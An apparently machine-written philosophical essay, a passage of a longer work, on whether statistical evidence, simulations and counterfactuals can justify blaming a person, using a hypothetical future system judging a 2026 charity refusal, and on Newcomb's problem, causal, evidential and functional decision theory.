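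Reluctance to accept uncertainty cannot fully explain why courts reject some statistical evidence. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus clearly, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus was the company's is the same in both cases, but courts will usually accept the witness's testimony and reject the market-share evidence.

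In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) looks at what caused the evidence to explain why a high probability may not justify a verdict. For example, Tice and Simonson independently try to kill a man. Tice fires 95 pellets, Simonson fires five, and one pellet kills him. The probability that Tice fired it is 95 percent, but the number of pellets each man fired has no causal connection with whose pellet hit. Thomson argues that if a jury convicts Tice of murder on this evidence and is right, it is right by luck. She thinks a just verdict needs evidence connected with the fact in a way that guarantees the fact, although jurors can only be more or less sure that they have such evidence.

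She describes three forms that the connection can take. In Ruth's case, the evidence could be an effect of her malice, such as a message that evening telling a friend she hoped the fund would collapse. It could also be a cause of her malice, such as a bitter quarrel with the fund's director the week before. In the third form, one cause produces both the act and the evidence. For example, the same hostility could lead Ruth to refuse the letter and to post a false review of the fund. Statistics can also be evidence of this third kind. If the make-up of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's rejection of a particular applicant.

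Enoch and colleagues call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In their example, only ten of the 1,000 spectators in a stadium bought tickets. A court that convicts one spectator, John, on that figure alone would have convicted him even if he had been one of the ten, so its belief in his guilt isn't sensitive. A belief based on a video of John climbing the fence can be sensitive even if the video isn't infallible, because there would probably be no such video if he had bought a ticket.

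Michael Pardo has instead proposed *safety*, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) defends sensitivity against his criticisms. Both tests distinguish how probable a verdict is from how the judge's evidence relates to the truth.

### Testing a profile and a simulation

A profile of Ruth built from her postcode, age and grocery bills fails both Thomson's test and the sensitivity test. If she had refused because she was short of money that week, her postcode would have been the same, and so would the model's output. But a statistical model could also draw on messages she wrote that evening. If malice would have changed what she wrote, the model's output could have the connection to her motive that both tests require. So the judge has to examine the model's inputs as well as its method.

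Her past behaviour is a harder case. If she had refused 50 earlier appeals out of spite, the judge would learn much more about her than about people in her postcode. Yet Enoch and colleagues suggest that character evidence can be seen as statistics about one person. Her record before March 2026 would be the same whatever her reason for refusing this letter. The record could still have Thomson's kind of causal connection if a lasting grudge explained both the earlier refusals and this one, but the judge would need some reason to think the grudge also caused this refusal.

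A simulation built from a scan of Ruth's brain just before she replied would do much better. A malicious Ruth would have had a different brain state, so the scan would have recorded the difference and the simulation would have deliberated differently. The same brain state would cause both her refusal and the simulated one, which is Thomson's third form of connection. This assumes the scan captured the details that mattered.

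The system of 2126 has no scan of Ruth, so it would have to fill the gaps in the archive with what people like her usually think. Any resentful thoughts in that part of the simulation would be there even if Ruth had felt none. Operators could test whether the verdict depended on that evening's messages by deleting them, but this would not show that the messages came from malice.

### What blame needs besides a good bet

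In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak distinguishes blaming someone from betting on their guilt. In her example, your phone disappears from a room that held only Jake and Barbara. You know almost nothing about either, but suppose you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is 10/11, or about 91 percent, so if you had to bet, you should bet on Jake. But if you accused him, he could fairly object that your evidence is only about men in general.

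Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says she saw Jake take it. The probability that he did it is slightly lower than before, yet Buchak thinks you can now reasonably believe it. She concludes that blame requires belief, and that belief depends on features of the evidence that a probability doesn't capture. A guilty look could have the same effect as the witness, because Jake probably wouldn't look guilty if he were innocent. The fact that he is a man doesn't have this effect, since it would be true whether or not he took the phone.

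The way people adjust blame supports her view. They normally blame someone in proportion to how bad the act was, not how likely it is that the person did it. Someone who is 99 percent sure that a teenager stole a chocolate bar may feel mildly indignant, while someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she robbed a hungry orphan withholds blame, even if the probability multiplied by the seriousness of the act is larger. By the same reasoning, a judge who thinks there is a 16 percent chance that Ruth acted from malice should not blame her 16 percent as much as they would blame a person known to be malicious.

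Buchak thinks it would be wrong to blame a person for stealing even if 99.9 percent of similar people stole. She argues that this reluctance to blame can't be explained by saying it is especially unfair to condemn someone because of a group they belong to, since a high enough probability could outweigh that unfairness.

### The argument that probability is enough

Some philosophers and legal scholars think this reluctance to rely on statistics is a bias. Eyewitnesses make mistakes and their memories are easily distorted, so courts that reject good statistics in favour of a less reliable witness will convict more innocent people. All evidence is also statistical in some sense, since a court trusts a witness because similar witnesses are usually right. Thomson accepts this, but says that statistics about witnesses help a court judge whether the event caused the testimony, while the number of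 pellets Tice fired gives the court no such causal link to assess.

Enoch and colleagues developed the sensitivity test, but they agree with the critics on a central point. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children: one that convicts only on evidence that provides knowledge of guilt, or one that doesn't meet this standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would make a fetish of knowledge, a charge they return to in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that such concerns about knowledge do not straightforwardly imply that statistics should be insufficient for legal responsibility.

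Enoch and colleagues therefore defend the law's caution on practical grounds. If John knows that the court will convict everyone in the stadium, he has little reason to buy a ticket. The threat of punishment gives a person almost no reason to behave well when her conduct makes almost no difference to the verdict. The argument does not cover every case, and *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts accept statistical evidence as sufficient in lawsuits over harmful substances.

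A comparison can also make the case of the prisoners seem less puzzling. If a court convicted all 100, it would certainly punish one innocent man. If it tried 100 unrelated people on eyewitness evidence that was 99 percent reliable, it would also punish one innocent person on average, and that person would suffer just as much. Anyone who rejects only the first needs to explain why the source of the error matters, apart from its frequency.

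The argument from accuracy is strongest when someone has to act. A court that leaves an injured person without compensation also makes a serious mistake, whereas the judge in 2126 loses little by withholding blame from Ruth, who died long ago. Thomson weighs the risk of a false assertion against what people would lose without it to rely on. If a hungry friend asks, a person who remembers putting chicken in the fridge can say that it's there, but she ought to get up and look if a false answer would cause a terrible loss. The system can't look again at Ruth's kitchen in 2026, but it can leave the charge undecided. It therefore has no good reason to condemn her on a profile, even if courts sometimes must rely on one. Enoch and colleagues leave open whether moral blame, unlike legal policy, has to rest on knowledge.

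### Blame for a choice she never faced

The system could also accuse Ruth of something she would have done in other circumstances. Perhaps she would have refused even if a friend had begged her. In the invented example of 1,000 candidate minds, 540 would have given to the friend and 460 would have refused. More records might reduce that disagreement, but only if there is a fact about what the real Ruth would have done.

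Theologians have argued about such facts for centuries. In 1588, the Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina tried to explain how God could plan history in detail while people remained free. In his account, God knows what must be true, such as the truths of arithmetic, and what is true because he decided to create this world. Molina placed a third kind of knowledge between these two, which theologians call *middle knowledge* and which covers what any possible person would freely do in any situation. These truths could have been otherwise, and God doesn't choose them, but he can use them to decide which people and situations to create.

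Supporters of the doctrine often cited a story from the First Book of Samuel. David, hiding in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come for him and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both. David leaves, so neither event takes place. If God's answers described free choices that people would have made, there must be truths about such choices.

In his 1977 article *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Robert Adams asked what could make it true that a person would freely have made a particular choice, such as that Saul would have besieged the town if David had stayed. Logic doesn't make this true, and neither does a cause that rules out every alternative, because then Saul's choice wouldn't be free as Molina understood freedom. Saul's character and intentions can't settle it either, since a free person may act out of character or change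 his mind. A prediction about a real future choice can at least be true because the choice eventually happens, but David left, so Saul never besieged the town. Philosophers call this problem the *grounding objection*. Adams allowed that it could be true that Saul would *probably* have besieged the town, but Molina needed it to be true that he would have.

Alvin Plantinga replied that he was more confident that some statements about free choices are true than that every truth needs something to make it true. Others compare such statements with statements about the past. Saul's earlier choices no longer exist, but it's still true that he made them. The comparison is imperfect because those choices did once exist. Another reply is that it is a basic fact about Saul that he would have come. This avoids the demand for an explanation, but an observer without God's knowledge would have no way to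 discover the fact.

The difficulty largely disappears if human choices are determined. Given Ruth's exact state, the laws of nature and a complete description of the imagined situation, only one decision would follow. The judge would still need to complete the description, because "if a friend had asked" leaves open which friend, on what day and in what words, and Ruth might have agreed to give in some of these situations but not in others. Without determinism, the archive might support a claim about what she would probably have done, but that claim would describe her tendencies, and tending to refuse is different from having let a friend down.

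### How much luck should count

Even if the judge knew exactly what Ruth would have done, whether to blame her for it would be a separate question. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel described a man who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp, but might have lived a quiet life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man lived quietly in Argentina, but might have become such an officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. People condemn the first man and not the second. Nagel calls such cases, where blame depends on something outside a person's control, *moral luck*.

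We have good reasons to judge people by what they did. The officer's choices actually harmed people, and those victims have a complaint against him but not against the man in Argentina. The man in Argentina never decided to do wrong in the officer's situation, and he may have gone abroad because he disliked what was happening at home. Blaming people for everything they would have done in other circumstances could also make almost everyone guilty of something dreadful, since most people would probably behave badly in some of them.

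The argument that this is arbitrary starts from the widely held principle that people aren't to blame for what they can't control. Neither man controlled German history. If the only difference between them is where they lived in the 1930s, it seems unfair to treat one as a monster and the other as a decent neighbour. In his 2002 article *Taking Luck Seriously*, Michael Zimmerman therefore argues that a person who would freely have done wrong in other circumstances can be as blameworthy as someone who did it, although there is no act for which the first is to blame.

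Nagel did not think the conflict had a simple solution. It is hard to give up the idea that people can be blamed only for what they control, but a judge who discounts everything that depends on luck, including upbringing and temperament, may find almost nothing left to blame anyone for. Zimmerman's view also depends on the kind of truths Adams doubted, so it offers little help to a judge who knows only what Ruth would probably have done.

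Luck also affects results. Nagel compared a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian with one who swerves onto an empty pavement. Thomson similarly notes that if Tice's pellets all missed, it was no credit to him. But she argues that this doesn't justify convicting him of murder, because the heavier charge requires proof that he caused the death. In the same way, evidence that Ruth would have done something worse can't replace proof of what she did.

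### What she could understand and act on

Even when the charge concerns a real act, some claims about what the person would have done in other circumstances seem unavoidable. If Ruth was so ill that no reason for giving could have moved her, most people would excuse her. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a person is responsible for an act only if the process behind it was her own and could respond to reasons.

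Fischer and Ravizza's condition has two parts. First, the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who sees that a $1,000 debt is a reason not to give, but thinks a $10,000 debt is not, fails this requirement. Second, the process that led to her act must be able to turn reasons into action. They thought the second part was met if, in at least one possible situation with a good reason to act differently, the same process would have led her to do so for that reason.

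Alfred Mele objected that the ability to act on some reason can be too easy a test for blame. He imagined a man whose fear of going outside is so strong that he would miss his daughter's wedding, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. That he would flee a fire shows that he can act on some reason, but it is little evidence that he is to blame for missing the wedding.

A simulation could help answer this question. Within each candidate mind, operators would vary the reasons, for example by making the research more urgent or reducing Ruth's debts, while keeping her way of deciding fixed. If 540 candidates would give and 460 would not, that doesn't show that Ruth could have done either, because each candidate might be unable to do otherwise. The split measures the judge's ignorance, not Ruth's capacities. A statistical model could show that people with her symptoms often respond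 to reminders or to a friend's request, but not that she could have responded that week.

The judge must also work out what Ruth knew. Suppose the fund's research cured a disease in 2041. If the fund had published only a vague plan by March 2026, she could reasonably have thought it would waste her money. But her ignorance might not excuse her if she was responsible for it. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't read a recent journal that warns of the danger. His main fault may be that he didn't read the journal. To blame Ruth on similar grounds, the judge would need evidence that she had a duty and a fair opportunity to find out more. Showing that better information existed would not be enough.

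### Knowing how it turned out

People judging the past find it very hard to ignore what happened later, a tendency called *hindsight bias*. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them nothing about the result and gave each of the others one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who weren't told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, compared with 57 percent among those told that the British had won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and it still influenced their estimates.

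Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight bias on blame in 1995. One group of participants decided, as if at a planning hearing, whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Another group saw parallel evidence as jurors in a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure designed to reduce the bias had no significant effect.

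*Outcome bias* is the tendency to think a decision was worse because it turned out badly, even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in five studies of students. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble, knowing that 8 percent of patients died from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when the man survived than when he died. Students asked whether outcomes should influence such ratings generally said no, but outcomes still influenced their own ratings. A 2023 replication with 692 people found the same effect.

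Outcomes can be useful evidence when a judge doesn't know what a person knew, because a bad result may reveal a risk that the person ignored. Baron and Hershey removed this reason to consider outcomes by telling participants that they had all the relevant information. But the participants judged short descriptions, so the effect of outcomes on judgment might be larger or smaller after a long investigation of a real case.

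One precaution is to hide from Ruth's judge everything that happened after March 2026. Engineers could try to build a model using only earlier text, and human reviewers could assess the letter without learning what became of the fund. But if the system examines refusals only when the research later proved important, reviewers could guess the outcome from the charge itself. To prevent this, they would have to judge a mixture of appeals, including many from funds that achieved nothing.

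### Answering the charge

The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues that a criminal trial both determines whether a defendant is guilty and calls her to answer the charge. The real Ruth could say that the system had misunderstood a joke in her messages, name someone who knew she had already given in cash, or give a reason no one had thought of. She could also accept the facts and argue that nobody owes $500 to a stranger's fund. If the judge convinced her that she had done wrong, she could admit it and apologise.

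A simulation built from her archive could produce all of these replies, but its testimony would be guesswork wherever the archive lacked the relevant information. The real Ruth's confession might be evidence of malice because malice helped to cause it, but a confession from one candidate mind would add no evidence beyond the records the system used to build it.

The simulation could still be useful as an advocate, by finding innocent explanations that the judge had missed. In 897, Pope Stephen VI put the corpse of an earlier pope, Formosus, on trial and appointed a deacon to speak for it. A good deacon might have exposed weaknesses in the accusation, but he couldn't have reported what Formosus had been thinking or admitted guilt on his behalf. A copy made from a scan of Ruth's brain could do more, because it would have her memories of that evening. But its apology would not be hers unless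 the copy was Ruth.

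## When does being predicted change which choice is rational?

Ruth answered the fund's letter without knowing that anyone would model her, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem knows that a predictor has already forecast her choice and must decide whether that gives her a reason to choose differently. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about this even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

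### How good the predictor has to be

Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice you make. An evidential decision theorist asks how much money you should expect given each choice. If you take one box, the million is there with probability R. If you take both, you always get the $1,000, but the million is there only if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − R.

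One box: R × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One box is worth more when 2R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,001,000, which means that R must be above 0.5005.

| Predictor's accuracy | Expected from one box | Expected from both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

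The threshold is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, R would have to be above 55 percent.

The calculation also requires you to think that R applies to you, given everything you know about yourself. Suppose you learn that the predictor sorts people by postcode and expects everyone in yours to take both boxes. The opaque box is then empty whatever you do. Your choice is no longer evidence about its contents, so an evidential theorist would take both boxes too.

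### The argument for taking both

Causal decision theorists accept these averages but deny that they should guide your choice. Suppose that before you choose, you assign probability p to the million being in the box. Your choice can't change p, because the predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p. The evidential calculation has a different result because it uses a probability of R for people who take one box and 1 − R for people who take both.

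Nozick imagined a friend standing behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. She isn't allowed to speak to you, but you know she would tell you to take both boxes, whether she sees a million dollars or nothing.

Evidential theorists reply that the causal theorists' advice seems to make people poor, an objection known as "Why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists answer that the people who took both boxes never had a million dollars in front of them, and that they did as well as they could with the boxes they got.

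### A predictor that someone could build today

Neal thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers rarely say how the predictor works. His own predictor needs no new technology. It sorts people into groups and predicts each person's choice from the share of their group that takes one box.

Asking people what they would do is an unreliable way to learn those shares. Neal suggests that a rich and unscrupulous predictor could instead stage fake games, telling the players that its forecasts are, say, 80 percent accurate. If their choices turn out to be less predictable than that, it repeats the exercise with a lower figure until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. It can then run real games and state its accuracy truthfully.

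In one of his examples, 80 percent of people belong to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belong to a group in which 55 percent do. A predictor that guessed the more common choice in each group would be right about 73 percent of the people who take one box and 89 percent of those who take both. To make the two rates equal, the predictor guesses that everyone in the smaller group and a random 13.9 percent of the larger group will take one box. It is then right about 77 percent of the people who make each choice.

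In another example, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 percent of members take one box. Everyone else takes both. The predictor expects one box from a random 94 percent of the group and from nobody outside it. It cannot tell which members will take one box, and it is wrong about most of the group, but it is still right about 94 percent of the people who take one box and 94 percent of the people who take both.

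These populations are invented. The closest Neal comes to real data is a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65 percent took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have been right about 70 percent of the time. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so that figure is probably too high. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Still, a real predictor would need to be right only slightly more than half the time for the two theories to conflict.

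Neal's 77 percent example shows why he would take both boxes. Within each group, the predictor's forecast has no connection with what a particular member chooses. The averages follow from his figures:

| | Average for taking one box | Average for taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

People who take one box are much richer overall because most of them belong to the smaller group, where every opaque box is full. But within each group, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take one, and taking one box doesn't move anyone into the smaller group.

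### From smoking to the boxes

To persuade people who would still take one box, Neal starts with a case in which nearly everyone reasons causally. Susan enjoys smoking. In her world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Almost all philosophers think she should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion.

Evidential theorists can agree. They say that Susan can already infer from her craving that she probably has the lesion. Once she has noticed the craving, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*.

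Neal then changes the story so that everyone craves cigarettes and knows all the facts, and the lesion instead affects how people reason about decisions. Susan can no longer infer from a craving whether she has the lesion. She learns whether she reasons like someone with the lesion only by making up her mind, so evidential theory seems to require her to abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke, for the same reason as before.

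In his next case, the predictor makes one forecast for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. You know that 80 percent of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. If you consider yourself typical and start with no idea which choice is more common, your own decision is evidence about the majority. By Bayes' rule, after taking one box you should be 80 percent confident that the opaque boxes are full. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't support taking one box here.

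The ordinary Newcomb problem with a statistical predictor differs mainly in having several groups instead of one. Neal concludes that anyone who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and would take both boxes when the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, should take both here too. He suspects people resist this conclusion because the causes connecting their choice with the forecast are numerous and obscure, whereas a lesion is easy to picture.

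He also gives an example in which evidential reasoning looks strange for a different reason. A conscientious liberal deciding whether to vote knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and that her decision is evidence of whether other conscientious people will vote. Voting would therefore be evidence that her candidate will lose, so evidential reasoning gives her a reason to stay at home, even though her vote can only help her candidate.

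### What evidential theorists can say

Arif Ahmed defends evidential theory in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Neal discusses several of his arguments, including one that would rule out a lesion that works through reasoning rather than craving. Ahmed argues that if a lesion makes people smoke, it must also do so in people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of it. The two decision theories don't conflict for those people, so the lesion can't work by making them prefer one theory to the other. It has to work through their desires, which they can notice. Neal replies that everyone in his story knows the facts and has the same desires, so only their reasoning can explain the difference in their choices. His story is coherent, but it is so odd that intuitions about it are weaker evidence than intuitions about the original case.

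Ahmed has a better answer to the table of averages. Suppose a free test would tell you which group you belong to. Once you knew, you would take both boxes whatever the result, but Ahmed denies that you should therefore take both without the test. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only until you learn the result, so the problems before and after the test are different and can have different solutions. Anyone who insists that the change doesn't matter, because your choice has no causal effect in either case, is assuming that only causal effects matter, which is the point in dispute.

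He also uses the causal theorists' favourite complaint, "You could have done better", against them. In his *Newcomb insurance* problem, the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The other box is empty. After choosing but before looking, you must bet on whether the predictor was right. You win $25 or lose $75 if you bet that it was right, and win $75 or lose $25 if you bet that it was wrong.

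| What you do | Total if the predictor expected one box | Total if it expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is 80 percent accurate, betting that it was right gains $5 on average, so a causal theorist who has already chosen her boxes will make that bet. But whether she took one box or both, she would have got $50 more by making the other choice and betting the other way, whatever the predictor expected. She complains that people who take one box in the original problem could have done better in every case, and the same is now true of her. Ahmed admits that evidential theorists end up in this position too, but he aims only to show that the complaint doesn't favour causal theory.

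Neal replies that nobody could build this predictor from statistics. A causal theorist who leans towards taking both boxes and betting against the predictor will realise that it probably expected this, which makes taking one box look better. Once she leans towards one box, taking both looks better again. Her final choice depends on where she is in this cycle when time runs out, and group averages couldn't predict that accurately enough. Only a detailed simulation could, and he calculates that both theories would then support taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. This makes the case less threatening in practice, but it doesn't fully answer Ahmed, because an argument can fail in an imaginary case even if nobody could build the predictor.

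### When the predictor runs your thoughts

Neal argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only if it scanned people and simulated their thoughts in detail. He assumes that consciousness depends on how a mind works rather than what it is made of, so the simulated person would be conscious. She would sit in a simulated room with two simulated boxes, and she could not tell from her experience that she wasn't the original.

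Suppose you are in that room, or in the real one. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000, as before. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor puts a million dollars in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the causal benefit of taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Causal theorists should therefore take one box. This is consistent with their principle, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box and causes the million to be there. With these prizes, a probability of being the simulation above 1 in 1,001 is enough, so the odds don't have to be even.

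This result depends little on the predictor's accuracy. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after a good simulation. If the assistant made this mistake three times in ten, the predictor would be only about 70 percent accurate, but taking one box in the simulation would still raise the chance of a million dollars by 40 percentage points. A causal theorist with even odds of being the simulation would expect to gain $199,500 more by taking one box than by taking both. She would still take both boxes with the statistical predictor, which is right 94 percent of the time.

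The argument works only if the simulated person cares what the real one gets. The simulation will probably end soon after the choice, so someone who would care only about her own future if she were simulated has no reason to leave the $1,000. Neal thinks such indifference to the real person would be bizarre in someone who shares almost all of her thoughts and may be her. The argument also fails if simulations aren't conscious, because you would then know that you were real. In that case, Neal would treat the simulation like any other statistical method.

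A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and predict whichever choice most of them make. Neal works out the best strategy if it runs three and you can randomize your choice in a way it can't foresee. Every version of you, real or simulated, takes one box with the same probability, but each chooses independently. The best probability is about 99.983 percent, so each version takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

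The real person randomly takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games and gains $1,000 each time, which is worth about 17 cents a game. The predictor leaves the box empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both, which happens about once in 12 million games and costs about 8 cents a game on average. Random choice therefore earns about 8 cents a game more than always taking one box. A common reason for taking one box is that you and your simulations must all make the same choice. Neal thinks the gain, though trivial, refutes this reason, because here you do best when you occasionally differ from them.

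### Choosing for every process that computes your choice

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach the same choice without asking whether you might be the simulation. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in a situation and returns an act. They argue that you should ask which output would have the best results, given that the same function may be running elsewhere.

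Two calculators that multiply 17 by 23 will both show 391. Neither causes the other's answer, but they agree because they compute the same thing. Levinstein and Soares (2020) call this relation *subjunctive dependence* in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If the predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, its forecast and your choice agree for the same reason. A functional decision theorist who imagines taking both boxes therefore imagines that the model also predicted "both" and that the box is empty, so she takes only that box.

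She would smoke if she were Susan, because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision and stays the same whatever she decides. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory's main attraction is that it earns more than causal theory in Newcomb's problem and also does better than evidential theory in the smoking case.

They also claim that it beats both theories in a problem called *Parfit's hitchhiker*. You are dying in a desert, and a selfish driver who is good at reading people will take you to town only if she expects you to pay her once you arrive. In town, paying does you no further good, so causal and evidential theorists would keep their money. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind. A functional theorist would pay, because the decision made in town is the same one the driver predicts in the desert.

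The same reasoning would lead a functional theorist to leave the $1,000 even if both Newcomb boxes were transparent and the million dollars were in plain view. Most causal and evidential theorists would take both boxes, since they can see what is in them.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion causes a craving to smoke | Smoke | Smoke, if the tickle defence works | Smoke |
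| Statistical predictor | Both boxes | One box | Disputed |
| Predictor runs a conscious simulation | One box | One box | One box |
| Good predictor, both boxes transparent | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, thinks the last row is enough to reject the theory because it conflicts with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who is certain what each option will give her should take the one that gives her most. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that whether the theory's followers do better depends on how one counts. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes are richer. Functional theorists do better only if one also counts how often each kind of person finds the box full.

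Schwarz also gives a case in which the theory seems to make people's whole lives worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory's output were "don't have children", he would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, although he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

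Defenders reply that a fair test rewards people for what they choose rather than which theory they hold, since anyone can invent a world that punishes the followers of a particular theory. This is a good answer to some of the critics' examples, such as a government that tortures functional theorists, but the case of the father is harder to dismiss because nobody in it punishes anyone.

Functional decision theory also has a technical problem. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent who compares two outputs has to suppose that at least one mathematical falsehood is true. In ordinary logic, everything follows from such a falsehood. If the function actually returns "one box", supposing that it returns "both" would let the agent derive that the box is empty and also that it is full. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat this as the theory's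 main unsolved problem. He suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which could be true or false without contradicting mathematics.

### Does a passport compute your decision?

Functional decision theory gives different advice depending on whether the predictor computes your decision, so anyone applying it needs a way to tell. MacAskill points out that a predictor might instead look only at your nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Such a predictor could easily be right more than 50.05 percent of the time without computing anything that resembles your reasoning.

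He then imagines a series of cases between a lesion and a full predictor, each slightly more sophisticated than the last. Functional theorists would take both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change would have to reverse the right choice, which he finds implausible. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a machine computes. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign whenever ours would show none. Its wiring alone doesn't determine whether it is computing the negative of every answer or the same answers in a country where the minus sign means "positive".

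A functional theorist could take both boxes when the predictor uses nationality, because your nationality, like the lesion, would be the same whatever you decided. This seems to be the most natural reading of the theory, but Neal points out that a functional theorist who takes both boxes can no longer ask causal theorists why they aren't rich, since people who take one box still leave richer on average.

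She could instead take one box because of how the predictor got its statistics. The Scots in its sample were also making decisions, and if some of them reasoned as she does, the output of her decision function was part of the data. Neal calls this argument "rather extravagant". It would be more reasonable if she knew that the sample consisted largely of functional theorists, and much less reasonable if most of the sample had followed a hunch.

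The sharp boundary is less of a problem if you are uncertain whether the forecast depends on your decision function. Suppose you think there is a probability c that it does, and that otherwise the forecast would be the same whatever you decided. Taking one box then gains an expected c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is the better choice if c is above 0.1 percent. As the cases become more like a real model of you, c can rise gradually, and the better choice changes when c crosses that threshold, as in any close calculation. But this assumes that "the forecast depends on my decision function" is true or false in each case, and MacAskill's calculator example is meant to cast doubt on that. Also, because the prizes are so unequal, a small suspicion that somebody is modelling you properly would dominate the decision.

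One practical test is whether the forecast would have been different if the person had reasoned her way to the opposite choice while her passport, postcode and habits stayed the same. The nationality predictor's forecast would have been the same, while a good simulation's would have changed. The test helps least with a model that captures part of her reasoning, such as her dislike of unsolicited letters, and fills in the rest from averages.

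### Two judges for Ruth

Suppose Ruth had known in March 2026 that the system of 2126 would predict her choice using only records from before her reply. If it predicted that she gave the $500, it would pay $10,000 to her great-grandchildren, whose money she values as much as her own. For an evidential theorist in her place who thought the system had a probability R of being right, the expected value of giving would be R × $10,000 − $500, and that of not giving would be (1 − R) × $10,000. She would therefore give if R were more than 52.5 percent, even if she didn't know how the system worked.

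A causal theorist's choice would depend heavily on how the system worked. If it relied on Ruth's postcode and grocery bills, which would already exist when the letter arrived, giving would cost her $500 without affecting the payment. If it ran a conscious simulation of her reading the letter, she might be that simulation, and at even odds giving would be worth $4,750 on average. A functional theorist would refuse if she were sure the system used only her postcode, but would give if she thought there was more than a 5 percent chance that its forecast depended on how she makes decisions.

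Today's digital twins are closer to the postcode case, because they miss most of what is particular to one person. A simulation built from her archive would be somewhere in between. It might reproduce her distrust of the charity, which her messages record, but a worry about rent that she never had might decide its forecast. Her choice would then be connected with the forecast only to the extent that the simulation's reasoning matched hers.

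A judge that condemned her based on her postcode would also fail the sensitivity test, because the verdict would have been the same however she reasoned.

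## What changes in a game when one player can simulate the other?

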